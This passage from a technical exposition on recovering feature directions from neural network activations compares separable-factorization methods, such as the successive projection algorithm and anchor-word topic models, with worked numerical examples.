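y = h / (p·h).

All the rescaled samples satisfy p·y = 1, so they lie on a flat slice through the cone. Substituting h = x_1 w_1 + … + x_n w_n shows that

y = Σ_i [x_i (p·w_i) / (p·h)] · [w_i / (p·w_i)].

The first bracket gives non-negative weights that add up to one, and the second is feature i's direction rescaled to lie on the slice. Mixtures are now weighted averages of pure samples, as they are in an image of the ground, so they can't lie beyond them.

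No such p exists for the pentagon. Its five directions add up to zero, so their inner products with any p also add up to zero and can't all be positive. This is also why its cone is the whole plane and has no extreme rays. By the same argument, no such p exists for any other arrangement in the table.

To store n features in n − 1 dimensions, a network must lose information about one combination of the strengths. Elhage and colleagues point out that, for equally important and equally sparse features, the best combination to lose is the one in which all features are active together, (1, 1, …, 1). If W maps this vector to zero, the feature directions add up to zero. The model then saves a dimension by discarding the total strength, the quantity needed to make the weights sum to one.

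Dividing by p·h anyway gives misleading results. In the pentagon with p = w_1, features 3 and 4 have an inner product of −0.81 with p, so the division reverses their samples. A pure sample of feature 3 ends up on the slice between features 1 and 5, where it looks like a mixture of the two. Samples nearly perpendicular to p cause a milder problem because the division magnifies them and any noise in them. *Hyperspectral Unmixing Overview* analyses a real aerial scene in which the scale factors ranged from about one third to 10.

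If the feature directions are linearly independent, the n equations p·w_i = 1 always have a solution, so a suitable p exists. For each feature i, there is also a u with u·w_i = 1 and u·w_j = −1 for all other features j, so every feature passes the vertex test too. But linear independence requires n to be at most d, so the guarantee covers only networks without superposition.

Some arrangements with n greater than d have a pointed cone. For example, the pentagon's cone becomes pointed if we add a third coordinate that records the total strength, which gives each direction an extra entry of 1. The vector p = (0, 0, 1) then has a positive inner product with every feature, and the slice is a pentagon with the five features at its corners. More generally, Donoho and Tanner prove that with random directions in large dimensions, adding a single row of ones to W can let every feature keep its own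 extreme ray even when features far outnumber dimensions. Without that row, the chance that the cone is pointed follows the same coin-toss formula as the vertex test.

A layer whose outputs are never negative, such as one ending in ReLU, also has a pointed cone, because a non-zero vector and its negative cannot both have only non-negative entries. All features then have a common slice, but some may lie inside it. In two dimensions, for example, a pointed cone has at most two extreme rays, so a third feature between the first two is never a corner.

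### The right direction with the wrong label

An activation can lie on a feature's ray without being pure. Suppose that features 1 and 2 form an antipodal pair, so w_2 = −w_1. When both are active,

h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 = (x_1 − x_2) w_1.

If x_1 is larger, the activation lies on feature 1's ray and looks like a weaker pure sample of it. An algorithm would get the direction right but wrongly label the sample as pure and underestimate feature 1's strength. If the strengths are equal, the two features cancel and the input looks empty.

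Treating an input that contains both members of an antipodal pair as a pure sample is harmless for finding directions, and even gives a few more usable samples. With two perpendicular pairs and a feature probability of 0.1, about 5% of the inputs whose activations lie on one of the four rays contain both members of a pair. These mislabelled samples do introduce an error into estimates of how often a feature occurs alone or how strong it usually is. *Into the Rabbit Hull* reports antipodal pairs among the directions recovered from DINOv2, so the issue is not limited to toy models.

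Arrangements without antipodal pairs have the same problem in a different form. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it by using the triangle's three directions for red, green and blue. A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) has the same activation as a salmon with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3), because equal amounts of all three colours cancel. If at most two colours are present, the activation determines the strengths, so any activation on the red ray must come from pure red.

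The pentagon lacks even this guarantee, because two active features of equal strength can produce a point on the ray of the feature between them. If their strengths differ, the point falls off that ray and gives a wrong direction. Co-activation in the pentagon affects both the direction and the label, whereas within an antipodal pair it affects only the label and the strength.

### Removing an offset first

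So far, an empty input has produced an activation of zero. In a trained network, the activations may instead follow

h = Wx + b,

where b is an unknown constant vector, unrelated to the offset in the toy model's decoder. The offset shifts the whole cloud without changing its shape. The vertices of the hull stay vertices, but the one for feature i is now at w_i + b, and its position no longer gives the feature's direction until one subtracts b.

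The offset distorts rays, cones and lengths more because they depend on where the origin is. Suppose that b points along w_1 in the pentagon and is three times as long. A pure sample of feature 2 then makes an angle of 16° with w_1 at full strength and less than 9° at half strength, while the correct angle is 72° at either strength. Dividing by length would therefore send pure samples of the same feature to different points instead of one. The shifted cloud also lies entirely on one side of the origin, so its cone is pointed and dividing by p·h seems to work, but the extreme rays it yields are a product of the offset.

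Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, measured how much an offset can distort angles in real networks. They clustered activations and measured the cosine similarity between cluster centres, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.362 in a layer of the small language model Pythia-160m and 0.298 in DINOv2. After they subtracted the mean activation, both averages fell to almost exactly zero, so most of the apparent similarity came from the cloud's offset from the origin. They also advise against dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, because this changes the angles in a way that depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

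Subtracting the mean removes exactly b only if the features' average contribution is zero. For independent, equally frequent features with the same distribution of strengths, the directions must add up to zero, as they do in the pentagon. For example, if two perpendicular features have a feature probability of 0.1 and strengths uniform between 0 and 1, their average contribution is 0.05 along each direction. Subtracting the mean then tilts a full-strength pure sample 3° away from its true direction, and a pure sample of strength 0.2 by 18°.

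Subtracting the mean also rules out the flat slice. The samples then add up to zero, so p·h averages zero for any p and can't be positive for every sample, even if the original data lay in a pointed cone. One therefore needs an estimate of b itself before dividing by p·h.

The activations of empty inputs all equal b apart from noise. At λ = 1, about 37% of inputs are empty, so b is easy to spot as the densest point in the data. At λ = 5, about 67 inputs in 10,000 are empty, and these may still form a visible cluster if the noise is small. At λ = 20, only about 2 in a billion are empty.

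## Finding corners with the methods of hyperspectral imaging

Remote-sensing researchers have searched clouds of pixels for corners since the 1990s, and their algorithms run on a matrix of activations without modification. The output is useful to the extent that activations mix the way pixels do.

### The linear mixing model

In a hyperspectral image, each pixel is a vector y of d numbers, one for each wavelength band. The linear mixing model describes it as

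y = a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + … + a_r w_r + noise,

where r is the number of endmembers, w_i is the spectrum of endmember i, and the weights a_i are the area fractions from before, which are never negative and add up to one. Apart from that last rule, this is the equation h = Wx again, with endmembers in place of feature directions and weights in place of feature strengths.

*Hyperspectral Unmixing Overview* explains that the linear model is accurate when each ray of light meets only one material on its way to the camera. A chessboard seen from far above looks grey because the camera can't separate the squares. The mixing happens inside the instrument, which records an average of their spectra weighted by area. Light that bounces off a leaf and then off the soil carries the two spectra multiplied together, which a weighted average can't reproduce. Intimate mixtures, such as sand made of several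 minerals, cause a similar problem because light passes from grain to grain. The linear model is still an acceptable approximation in many real scenes, according to the overview.

### The pure-pixel assumption

A pixel is pure if one of its weights is 1 and the rest are 0. *Self-Dictionary Sparse Regression for Hyperspectral Unmixing* (Fu, Ma and colleagues, 2014) defines the pure-pixel assumption as every endmember having at least one such pixel. This is the same as separability. *Fast and Robust Recursive Algorithms for Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* traces the assumption to a 1994 paper by Craig. In the same year, Boardman presented the pixel purity index (PPI), which projects all pixels onto many random directions and counts how often each pixel lands at an extreme. A trained analyst then picked the endmembers by eye from the pixels with the highest counts.

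In real scenes, the assumption fails if each pixel covers more ground than any single patch of some material, because that material then has no pure pixel. A sharper camera may solve this problem, but no camera can separate the tiny grains of an intimate mixture. Feng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hyperspectral Unmixing Based on Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, note that geometric methods struggle with highly mixed scenes because these lack pure pixels, although minimum-volume methods, which fit the smallest possible simplex around the data, can sometimes work without them.

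The definition of "pure" also depends on the purpose. The overview describes a brick pavement in which mortar covers only a small part of the area. Someone who doesn't need to measure the mortar may treat the bricks and mortar as a single endmember called "brick". Similarly, if one feature fires only when another does, a corner-finding method can at best return the sum of the two, which is a problem only if one needs to tell them apart.

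### N-FINDR and vertex component analysis

If every endmember has a pure pixel, the pure pixels form the largest simplex that any r pixels can form. The N-FINDR algorithm (Winter, 1999) searches for this simplex by trial and error. It starts with r pixels as provisional endmembers, replaces one of them with another pixel, and keeps the new pixel if the simplex's volume increases. It stops when no replacement increases the volume. On an aerial image of Cuprite, a mineral site in Nevada, the spectra it found closely matched reference spectra.

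*Vertex component analysis* (VCA; Nascimento and Bioucas-Dias, 2005) finds endmembers one at a time. It draws a random direction perpendicular to all the endmembers found so far, projects every pixel onto it and selects the pixel with the most extreme projection. Without noise, this works because projecting a simplex onto a line always puts a corner at each end.

Noise makes random directions unreliable. If it pushes a mixed pixel even slightly outside the simplex, that pixel becomes a corner of the data cloud, and some directions will select it. *Fast and Robust Recursive Algorithms* gives this as the reason PPI and VCA are not robust.

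### The successive projection algorithm

The successive projection algorithm (SPA) also finds one endmember at a time, but selects the longest vector instead of the extreme in a random direction:

1. Give each pixel j a residual v_j, which at the start equals the pixel itself.
2. Find the pixel with the longest residual and record it as an endmember. Call its residual u.
3. Remove the part of every residual that points along u, by replacing v_j with v_j − (u·v_j / u·u) u.
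4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are r endmembers.

The first pick is correct because a weighted average of different points is always shorter than the longest of them, so a mixed pixel is never the longest. Step 3 reduces the chosen endmember to zero. If the endmembers are linearly independent, the others stay nonzero and distinct, and every mixed pixel is still an average of the endmembers with the same weights. The same argument then applies to the next pick.

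The proof also covers pixels whose weights add up to less than one, such as pixels in shadow. The missing weight can be treated as weight on the origin, which has length zero and so can't make a mixture longer. The proof doesn't cover weights that add up to more than one, because they can make a mixture longer than any corner.

Chemists introduced SPA for this purpose in 2001, and other researchers have since rediscovered it several times. It selects the same columns as a matrix factorization method from 1965. *Fast and Robust Recursive Algorithms* reports that SPA took less than half a second on a laptop to find 15 endmembers in an image with 47,750 pixels and 188 bands.

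### A worked example

For example, a scene might have three pixels, which are the pure endmembers (3, 0) and (1, 2) and their equal mixture (2, 1). Their lengths are 3, 2.24 and 2.24, so SPA picks (3, 0) first. Removing the part along (3, 0) sets each pixel's first coordinate to zero, which leaves residuals of (0, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 1). The second residual is the longest, so SPA picks (1, 2) next and has found both endmembers.

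Now replace the second pure pixel with a mixture of 80% of (1, 2) and 20% of (3, 0):

0.8 × (1, 2) + 0.2 × (3, 0) = (1.4, 1.6).

SPA still picks (3, 0) first and the purest remaining pixel second, but that pixel, (1.4, 1.6), is 0.57 away from (1, 2), or 0.2 times the distance of 2.83 between the endmembers. With two endmembers, the error is always the unwanted share multiplied by this distance. If one component is at least ten times as strong as the other, the unwanted share is at most 1/11, so the error is at most 9% of the distance. Losing a pure pixel therefore does limited damage as long as a nearly pure one remains. However, the direction of (1.4, 1.6) already differs from that of (1, 2) by 15°.

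Unlike pixels in this model, activations can also have two strong features at the same time. Suppose the half-and-half mixture is 1.5 times as strong, which moves it from (2, 1) to (3, 1.5). Its length is now 3.35, so SPA picks it first. The two endmembers then have residuals of equal length, and a tie-break decides which one SPA picks second. SPA never finds the other endmember, because all residuals in a plane are zero after two picks. This happens for any scale factor above 1.34.

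The other two algorithms do slightly better on this mixture. With two endmembers, the volume N-FINDR maximizes is the length of the segment between them. The segment from (3, 0) to (1, 2) is still the longest, so N-FINDR finds both endmembers. It fails when the factor exceeds 1.91, as it does when both features are at full strength and the activation is (4, 2). VCA selects (3, 1.5) first for about 42% of random directions, and otherwise finds both endmembers.

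In this example, we can easily repair the scale by dividing each vector by the sum of its coordinates. This moves (3, 1.5) back to the midpoint between the two rescaled endmembers, and SPA works again. Dividing each vector by its length instead would not help, because all vectors would then have length 1 and SPA's first pick would be arbitrary.

### What SPA guarantees under noise

Gillis (2013), in *Successive Nonnegative Projection Algorithm for Robust Nonnegative Blind Source Separation*, states the guarantee for SPA in terms of a noise level ε, the length of the largest noise vector on any pixel. If ε is at most of order

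σ_min(W) / (√r κ²(W)),

then every true endmember lies within a distance of order

ε κ²(W)

of one of the pixels that SPA selects. "Of order" means up to a constant factor that doesn't depend on the data.

W is the matrix whose columns are the r endmembers. Its smallest singular value, σ_min(W), is the shortest length of Wv for any unit vector v, and is close to zero if one endmember is nearly a combination of the others. The largest singular value, σ_max(W), is the greatest such length. The condition number κ(W) is σ_max(W) divided by σ_min(W). It equals 1 if the endmembers are perpendicular and equally long, and grows as they become harder to tell apart. For two endmembers of equal length, κ² is 3 at an angle of 60°, 14 at 30° and 131 at 10°. SPA therefore tolerates less noise, and magnifies it more, when the endmembers are similar.

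*Fast and Robust Recursive Algorithms* also gives explicit constants. For the endmembers (3, 0) and (1, 2), its theorem requires ε to be below 0.0022 and limits the error to 213 times ε. Both bounds are very conservative. In the scene with the two pure pixels and the unscaled mixture, noise of length 0.3 on every pixel can't change either pick, so the error is no larger than the noise.

This gap exists partly because the proof is loose and partly because the bound covers the worst case. *On the Robustness of the Successive Projection Algorithm* (Barbarino and Gillis, 2024) proves a better bound for two endmembers, in which the error grows with κ instead of κ². (The paper defines κ slightly differently, as the length of the longest endmember divided by σ_min.) In the example, this reduces the bound from 213ε to about 29ε. For three or more endmembers, the paper proves that the factor κ² is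 unavoidable in the worst case, by constructing data for which SPA's second pick has an error of that order. The error of the first pick always grows only with κ.

### Weak features as noise

The guarantee allows for some features that SPA doesn't find, as long as they are weak. Split the activation into r main features and the rest:

h = (x_1 w_1 + … + x_r w_r) + (x_{r+1} w_{r+1} + … + x_n w_n).

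If W contains only the main directions, the second bracket acts as the noise. When all directions have length 1, the length of this bracket is at most the sum of the weak features' strengths. *Fast and Robust Recursive Algorithms* also treats endmembers with very faint spectra as noise.

For example, adding a third feature with a strength of at most 0.1 to the three-pixel scene moves each pixel by at most 0.1. SPA still makes the same two picks, each within 0.1 of the true corner. If four such features fire together and point in similar directions, they can move a pixel by 0.4, and SPA is no longer certain to make the same picks.

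The condition becomes much stricter as the number of main features grows. With 100 perpendicular main directions of length 1, the explicit constants require ε to be below about 0.0006, so a single extra feature with a strength of 0.001 exceeds the limit. The theorem's constants are also too strict here, but ε is still a maximum over all samples, so a feature that is usually weak and occasionally strong doesn't count as noise.

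### A test on simulated scenes

*Fast and Robust Recursive Algorithms* compared SPA with PPI, VCA and simplex volume maximization (SiVM), which builds a large simplex one pixel at a time. Each simulated scene had 200 bands and 20 endmembers. In half of the tests, the mixed pixels were the midpoints between all pairs of endmembers, moved away from the average endmember by a fraction δ of their distance from it. In the other half, the mixtures were random, each endmember had two pure pixels, and every band of every pixel had Gaussian noise with standard deviation δ. The table shows the largest δ at which each algorithm found all 20 endmembers in every scene.

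| Condition number of W | Type of disturbance | SPA | PPI | VCA | SiVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 11 | midpoints pushed outwards | 0.252 | 0.175 | 0 | 0.126 |
| about 11 | Gaussian noise | 0.238 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.224 |
| 1,000 | midpoints pushed outwards | 0.011 | 0 | 0 | fails without noise |
| 1,000 | Gaussian noise | 0.00017 | 0 | 0 | fails without noise |

SPA tolerated the most noise in all four tests. The criterion is strict, so an algorithm with a zero may still have found some of the endmembers. In the third test, VCA found more than 97% of the endmembers for δ up to 0.01, and SPA did for δ up to 0.05.

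Two of the zeros matter for activations. PPI failed under Gaussian noise even with a low condition number because two pure pixels of the same material split the count that one would otherwise receive. With activations, a common feature can have thousands of pure samples at similar strengths, so each would receive an even smaller share. VCA failed on the pushed midpoints because any outward push turns them into corners. Co-activation can similarly push mixtures of features outward and double their distance from the origin, but in the first test SPA tolerated a push of only about a quarter.

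SPA also withstood far more noise in the test than the theorem guarantees. With the average values for the second test, the theorem would guarantee success only up to a δ of about 0.00003, and SPA withstood nearly 8,000 times that.

### Recent improvements

The usual remedy for similar endmembers is preconditioning, which applies a linear transformation to bring them closer to perpendicular before SPA selects them. One simple version runs SPA twice and uses the first result to choose the transformation for the second run. The second run reduces the worst-case error from order εκ² to order εκ. Barbarino and Gillis tested this version on simulated data with 40 bands, 10 endmembers and midpoints pushed outwards. Plain SPA found all endmembers for pushes up to 0.182, and the two-run version did so up to 0.380. Centring the data and adding a constant coordinate before the two runs raised the limit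 to 0.417.

*Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) describes SPA as the most widely used algorithm for separable data and preconditioned SPA as the most robust. It also derives an error bound for a minimum-volume method on separable data and compares it with the bounds for those two algorithms, but leaves open whether the minimum-volume bound is the best possible.

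Other methods use the fact that a dataset often contains several nearly pure samples of each component. Taking the mean or median of these samples gives a better estimate of the component than a single extreme sample, which may be extreme because of noise. *A Provably-Correct and Robust Convex Model for Smooth Separable NMF* (2025) develops a method with proven guarantees for this "smooth" version of the problem. This approach suits activations because a dataset large enough to contain samples of every feature alone usually contains several such samples for most features.

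However, many convex methods scale poorly because, as Fu and colleagues point out, they use one variable for every pair of samples. That means a million variables for 1,000 pixels, and a trillion for a million activations. SPA's computation grows only in proportion to the number of samples. Selecting 1,000 directions from a million activations in 1,000 dimensions takes about two quadrillion arithmetic operations, which is manageable on a modern graphics processor.

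### Activations in place of pixels

Pure samples correspond to pure pixels. SPA requires the weights to be non-negative, as feature strengths are, but the data and endmembers can have negative entries. Repeated pure samples don't cause problems either. SPA would find every feature direction in a layer with no more features than dimensions and linearly independent directions, if the strengths in each sample added up to at most one and every feature appeared alone at full strength.

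The total strength of independent features can exceed that limit. Suppose a layer has 100 perpendicular feature directions of length 1, so there is no superposition, and each feature is active with probability 0.01 and a strength uniform between 0 and 1. Of 10,000 inputs, about 1,850 contain exactly two active features. In 21% of these, or about 400, the activation is longer than 1 and therefore longer than any pure sample can be. Samples with more active features are even longer on average. SPA's first pick is therefore almost certain to be a mixture, even though 58% of the non-zero samples are pure.

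*Fast and Robust Recursive Algorithms* proposes a way to handle a few outliers that could also be applied to such mixtures. One selects more candidates than there are endmembers, expresses all samples as mixtures of the candidates, and keeps the candidates that contribute most. A true feature direction should help explain many more samples than a chance mixture does. But the endmembers and outliers together must be linearly independent, so there can't be more of them than dimensions. The method might handle a few stray mixtures in a layer with more dimensions than features, but hundreds would use up the available picks.

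Rescaling the activations to restore the sum-to-one rule would be better, but it requires a pointed cone, and none of the toy model's regular arrangements has one.

The limit on the number of endmembers is harder to avoid. Each pick removes one dimension from the residuals, so SPA can return at most d directions. When there are more features than dimensions, σ_min(W) is zero and κ(W) is infinite, so the noise guarantee is vacuous. The guarantee could still be applied to a subset of at most d features, but only if the remaining features were weak enough in every sample to count as noise.

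The pentagon shows the limit even with ideal data. Suppose the data contain no mixtures and each of the five features has a pure sample at full strength. SPA picks one of them, say feature 1. The residuals of features 2 and 5 are then the longest, at 0.95, and SPA picks one of these. All residuals are now zero, so SPA has found two correct directions but gives no sign that the other three exist. With linearly independent endmembers and no noise, the residuals reach zero after exactly r picks, so the number of picks equals the number of endmembers. With superposition, they reach zero after at most d picks, however many features there are.

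If the weights do add up to one, a method can find one more endmember than there are dimensions. Barbarino and Gillis describe a variant of SPA that subtracts the first pick from every sample instead of projecting it away, which lets it find all three corners of a triangle in the plane. In their tests with 10 endmembers in 9 dimensions, plain SPA could find at most 9, while the version with centring, a constant coordinate and two runs found all 10 for pushes up to 0.302. One extra endmember makes little difference in a layer with 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, where plain SPA would miss at least 90% of the features. Finding more requires a different projection, such as that of cone-based methods, which remove only what non-negative combinations of the earlier picks can explain.

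## Anchor words in topic models and their counterpart in a network

Text analysis uses much the same corner-finding algorithms as hyperspectral imaging, but usually applies them to the rows of the data matrix instead of its columns. In a network, each column of the data matrix is the activation for one input, and each row contains the values of one neuron (one coordinate of the activation) across inputs. Superposition makes unmixed rows scarce but doesn't do the same to unmixed columns.

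### Topics as a matrix product

A topic model ignores the order of the words in a document and describes a topic by how often each word occurs in it. If a document is 70% sports and 30% finance, its expected word frequencies are the same weighted average of the two topics' frequencies. For N documents, this gives the familiar equation

H = WX,

where column i of W lists the frequencies of all d words in topic i, and X holds the weights of the n topics in each document. All entries are non-negative, and every column of W, X and H adds up to one. Topics are far fewer than coordinates, since a typical model has 50 to 100 topics and thousands or tens of thousands of words.

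We observe only samples from H. A 300-word news article is 300 random draws from its column, so most words in the vocabulary have a count of zero. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2012) point out in *Learning Topic Models* that so few words can't determine a document's weights exactly, even if we know the topics. But we can still recover the topics from enough short documents.

Earlier algorithms with guarantees either required every document to have only one topic or recovered only the space the topics span. Arora, Ge and Moitra instead assume that every topic has an anchor word, a word with probability at least p₀ in that topic and zero in all others. Their example is "soccer" for sports. Most documents about sports may not contain the word, but any document that does must be at least partly about sports. Ke, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Recent Advances in Text Analysis*, suggest "gunshot" for crime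 and "Nasdaq" for finance in a collection of news articles.

### From word counts to topics

In the version of Arora, Ge and colleagues (2012), in *A Practical Algorithm for Topic Modeling with Provable Guarantees*, the procedure has five steps:

1. Count how often each pair of words occurs in the same document, and put the counts in a matrix Q with one row and one column per word.
2. Divide each row by its sum. Row i then gives the probability of each possible second word in a document, given that the first is word i.
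3. Find the n extreme rows. Their words are the anchor words.
4. Express every other row as a weighted average of the anchor rows. The weight on an anchor estimates how often the word belongs to that anchor's topic.
5. Multiply these weights by the word's overall frequency, and rescale each topic so that its word frequencies add up to one.

Step 3 works because an anchor word can come from only one topic, so its row is the distribution of second words when the first word comes from that topic. Any other word could have come from several topics, so its row is an average of the anchor rows. Q combines counts from all the documents, which averages out much of the noise in each one.

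For example, suppose "soccer" and "rally" each make up half of the sports topic, while finance is 75% "Nasdaq" and 25% "rally". Half of the documents are 80% sports and 20% finance, and the other half are the reverse. With unlimited data, the rows after step 2 are:

| First word | Second word is "soccer" | "Nasdaq" | "rally" |
|---|---|---|---|
| soccer | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Nasdaq | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
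| rally | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The row for "rally" is two thirds of the "soccer" row plus one third of the "Nasdaq" row, so two thirds of its uses belong to sports. Since "rally" makes up 37.5% of all words, its sports uses make up 25%, the same share as "soccer". Sports is therefore half "soccer" and half "rally", which is correct. No document here is more than 80% about one topic, so a corner search among the documents would return two mixtures instead of the topics.

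The original algorithm of Arora, Ge and Moitra finds the anchors by solving a separate optimization problem for every word, and recovers the topics by inverting a matrix. It works even for very short documents, but its bound on the number of documents grows with n⁶ and 1/p₀⁶, so halving p₀ multiplies the bound by 64. The practical version replaces the optimization problems with SPA's selection rule, then reconsiders each pick given all the others. Steps 4 and 5 replace the matrix inversion, which often produced negative probabilities.

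Later work reduced the noise further. Ke and colleagues review Topic-SCORE, which compresses the word data to n − 1 dimensions for n topics before finding the corners. With three topics, the words become points in a flat triangle with the anchor words at its corners. Without the compression, the triangle would lie in a space with thousands of noisy dimensions.

Even when every topic has an anchor word, the rows of those words may not all be corners. *Learning mixed membership models with a separable latent structure* (Ding, 2015) gives an example with three topics, in which the weight of the third is always the average of the other two topics' weights. The row of the third topic's anchor word then lies halfway between the other two anchor rows, so the algorithm treats that word as an ordinary mixed word. The same problem occurs in the pentagon, where pure samples exist but are not corners.

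### Tests of the practical version

Arora and colleagues tested their algorithm on 295,000 New York Times articles, with a vocabulary of 15,000 words, and 1,100 abstracts from the machine-learning conference NIPS, with a vocabulary of 2,500. They mainly compared it with Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly reassigns each word to a topic at random, with probabilities based on the current assignments. They also generated synthetic documents from 100-topic models fitted to each collection, so they could compare the estimated topics with the true ones.

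The new algorithm was at least ten times as fast as Gibbs sampling. The faster of its two variants took 33 to 50 seconds, depending on the number of documents, including less than 6 seconds to find the anchor words. The algorithm was less accurate than Gibbs sampling on small synthetic collections but more accurate on large ones. With documents based on the NIPS abstracts, it was at least as accurate as Gibbs sampling from 40,000 documents onwards.

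Some error remained even with the exact matrix Q, which corresponds to infinitely many documents. To find out why, Arora and colleagues added an artificial anchor word to each topic, as frequent as the topic's most common word, and the error fell almost to zero. The topics fitted to real text therefore did not all have perfect anchor words, although the algorithm still gave useful estimates.

On the real documents, Gibbs sampling assigned a slightly higher probability to unseen text. The new algorithm's topics were more coherent, meaning their most common words occurred together more often, but they also shared more of those words with one another.

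### Rows and columns

Chen, He and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Topic Models*, note that one can impose separability either on the rows of the topic matrix or on the columns of the weight matrix. In H = WX, an anchor word is a row of W with a single non-zero entry. A pure document, which has only one topic, is a column of X with a single non-zero entry. The same distinction applies to images and networks:

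| Data | Unmixed column | Unmixed row |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Pure document | Anchor word |
| Hyperspectral image | Pure pixel | Wavelength band in which only one material reflects light |
| Network activations | Pure sample | Neuron that responds to only one feature |

The output of neuron j is

h_j = W_j1 x_1 + W_j2 x_2 + … + W_jn x_n.

If W_ji is the only non-zero coefficient for neuron j, then h_j = W_ji x_i, so the neuron gives the strength of feature i on every input, up to a constant factor. A pure sample instead gives the feature's direction. Both count as separability, but such a neuron depends on how the network stores features, while a pure sample depends on which features occur together.

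A neuron can be an anchor for only one feature, so every feature can have an anchor only if there are at least as many neurons as features (n ≤ d). In a layer with 10,000 features and 1,000 neurons, at least 9,000 features have no anchor. The actual number is probably higher, because each anchor neuron takes up a dimension that no other feature can use. If 500 neurons were anchors for different features, the other 9,500 features would share the remaining 500 dimensions, at 19 features per dimension instead of 10.

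No neuron can be an anchor in the pentagon, because four of the five directions would need a zero in the same coordinate, which would put them all on one line. Two perpendicular antipodal pairs come closer if they line up with the axes, since each neuron then responds to just two features, with a positive output for one and a negative output for the other.

Anchor neurons also depend on the choice of coordinates. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, rotating all activations changes W but not WᵀW, so the model's output stays the same. Training therefore doesn't favor lining features up with neurons, even when there are enough neurons for all of them. Text doesn't have this problem because its coordinates are words. Pure samples also stay pure under a rotation, because it doesn't change X.

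Negative coefficients are another obstacle. A word's frequency in a topic can't be negative, so every row of Q is an average of anchor rows. But a neuron can respond positively to one feature and negatively to another, so its row can lie outside the hull of the anchor rows.

Superposition can therefore rule out the use of anchors and still leave many pure samples if λ is small. Conversely, in a layer where each feature has its own neuron, every neuron is an anchor, but almost no samples are pure if λ is large.

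### Pure documents in real collections

The 2012 papers relied on anchor words rather than single-topic documents partly because real documents usually cover several topics. In *A provable SVD-based algorithm for learning topics in dominant admixture corpus*, Bansal, Bhattacharyya and Kannan fitted topic models to four collections and counted the documents with at least 95% of their weight on one topic. The share was 2.3% for NIPS papers, 5.1% for medical abstracts, 8.5% for New York Times articles and 39.5% for newsgroup posts. These figures depend on the fitted models, but they suggest that nearly pure documents are a minority but not rare. Among 30,000 newspaper articles, 8.5% is about 2,550 documents, or an average of 51 for each of the 50 topics.

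Bansal and colleagues also object that the guarantee for anchor words requires a single word with a high probability in its topic. If "run" were the anchor for baseball with p₀ = 0.1, one in ten words about baseball would have to be "run". They instead propose catchwords, a group of words such as "run", "hit" and "score" that are each more frequent in one topic than in any other and are together common in that topic.

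Their algorithm uses both rows and columns. It groups documents by their main topic, finds each group's catchwords, and averages the documents in which those catchwords are most frequent, because those documents are probably nearly pure. On 40,000 synthetic documents based on the NIPS papers, its average error was 0.115, compared with 0.308 for the anchor-word algorithm. On synthetic documents based on newsgroup posts, the two algorithms had about the same error, at 0.124 and 0.120.

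There is a stronger reason to look for unmixed columns in activations than in documents. Even a pure document is a poor estimate of its topic because it contains only a few hundred words, so one has to average many such documents. A recorded activation has no such sampling noise. One can also record millions of inputs, while the number of neurons is fixed. Catchwords don't remove this limit, because each topic needs at least one catchword of its own, so there can't be more topics than words.

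### Why random topics have near-anchor words

The artificial-anchor test showed that perfect anchors may be missing, but nearly perfect ones might be enough. Ding, Ishwar and Saligrama (2015), in *Most large topic models are approximately separable*, argue that large vocabularies almost guarantee them. Ding's thesis gives the details. It calls W approximately separable with tolerance τ (written λ in the thesis) if every topic i has some word j with

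W_ji > 0 and W_jk ≤ τ W_ji for every other topic k.

At τ = 0.01, this near-anchor word is at least 100 times as frequent in its own topic as in any other. At τ = 0, it is a true anchor. The condition applies to each of the other topics separately, so with 100 topics, the word's frequencies in the other 99 could add up to almost its frequency in its own. Being a near-anchor is therefore a weaker condition than being nearly pure in the earlier sense, which compared one feature with the sum of the rest.

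The theorem assumes that each topic is drawn independently from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a common assumption in topic modelling. To make such a draw, one generates an independent random number for each word from a gamma distribution with shape α and divides each number by their total. When α is small, a few words make up most of the topic. At α = 0.01, about half of the random numbers are below 10⁻³⁰, while a few are close to 1.

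This spread produces the near-anchors. With 50 topics and α = 0.01, about one word in eight has a highest value at least 100 times its second-highest. Each topic is equally likely to have the highest value, so about one word in 400 is a near-anchor for any given topic. A vocabulary of 12,419 words would contain about 31 near-anchors per topic.

Ding proves that the probability of approximate separability is at least

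1 − c₁n e^(−c₂dα) − n e^(−dr),

where c₁ and c₂ are constants and r is the probability that a random word is a near-anchor for a given topic, with the stricter tolerance τ/4. The stricter tolerance leaves room for differences between the topics' totals. For another constant c₃,

r ≥ (c₃/n) · (τ / (τn + 4 − τ))^(αn).

For fixed n, α and τ, the probability of failure falls exponentially as the vocabulary grows. More topics make near-anchors rarer, because a word's weight in one topic must dominate its weights in more other topics. The product αn matters most because it is an exponent. According to the thesis, a vocabulary of d words is sufficient if d/ln d is of order n(n − 1 + 1/τ)^(αn) and α is not extremely small. With 100 topics and τ = 0.01, this expression is about 20,000 at α = 0.01 and about 10²⁵ at α = 0.1, before multiplying by an unspecified constant.

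Because of these constants, the bound gives no actual probability for a particular vocabulary, so Ding also ran simulations. Each simulation generated 1,000 random topic matrices, using the vocabulary size and number of topics of a real benchmark and setting α and τ to 0.01.

| Benchmark | Words | Topics | Share approximately separable |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS | 12,419 | 50 | 100% |
| Wikipedia | 109,611 | 50 | 99.9% |
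| Twitter | 122,035 | 50 | 100% |
| New York Times | 102,660 | 100 | 99.6% |
| PubMed | 141,043 | 100 | 99.9% |

The argument is much like the earlier one about pure samples. In both cases, any one draw is unlikely to give an unmixed example of a given component, but there are many draws. The chance of missing at least one component is at most n e^(−dr) for words and about n e^(−qN) for samples, where q is the probability that a given feature appears alone. Sparsity keeps r and q from becoming tiny, and both fall steeply as the components become denser.

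In a network, however, d is the number of neurons, which is smaller than n under superposition. If τ is below 1, a neuron can't be a near-anchor for two features, so approximate separability is impossible when d < n.

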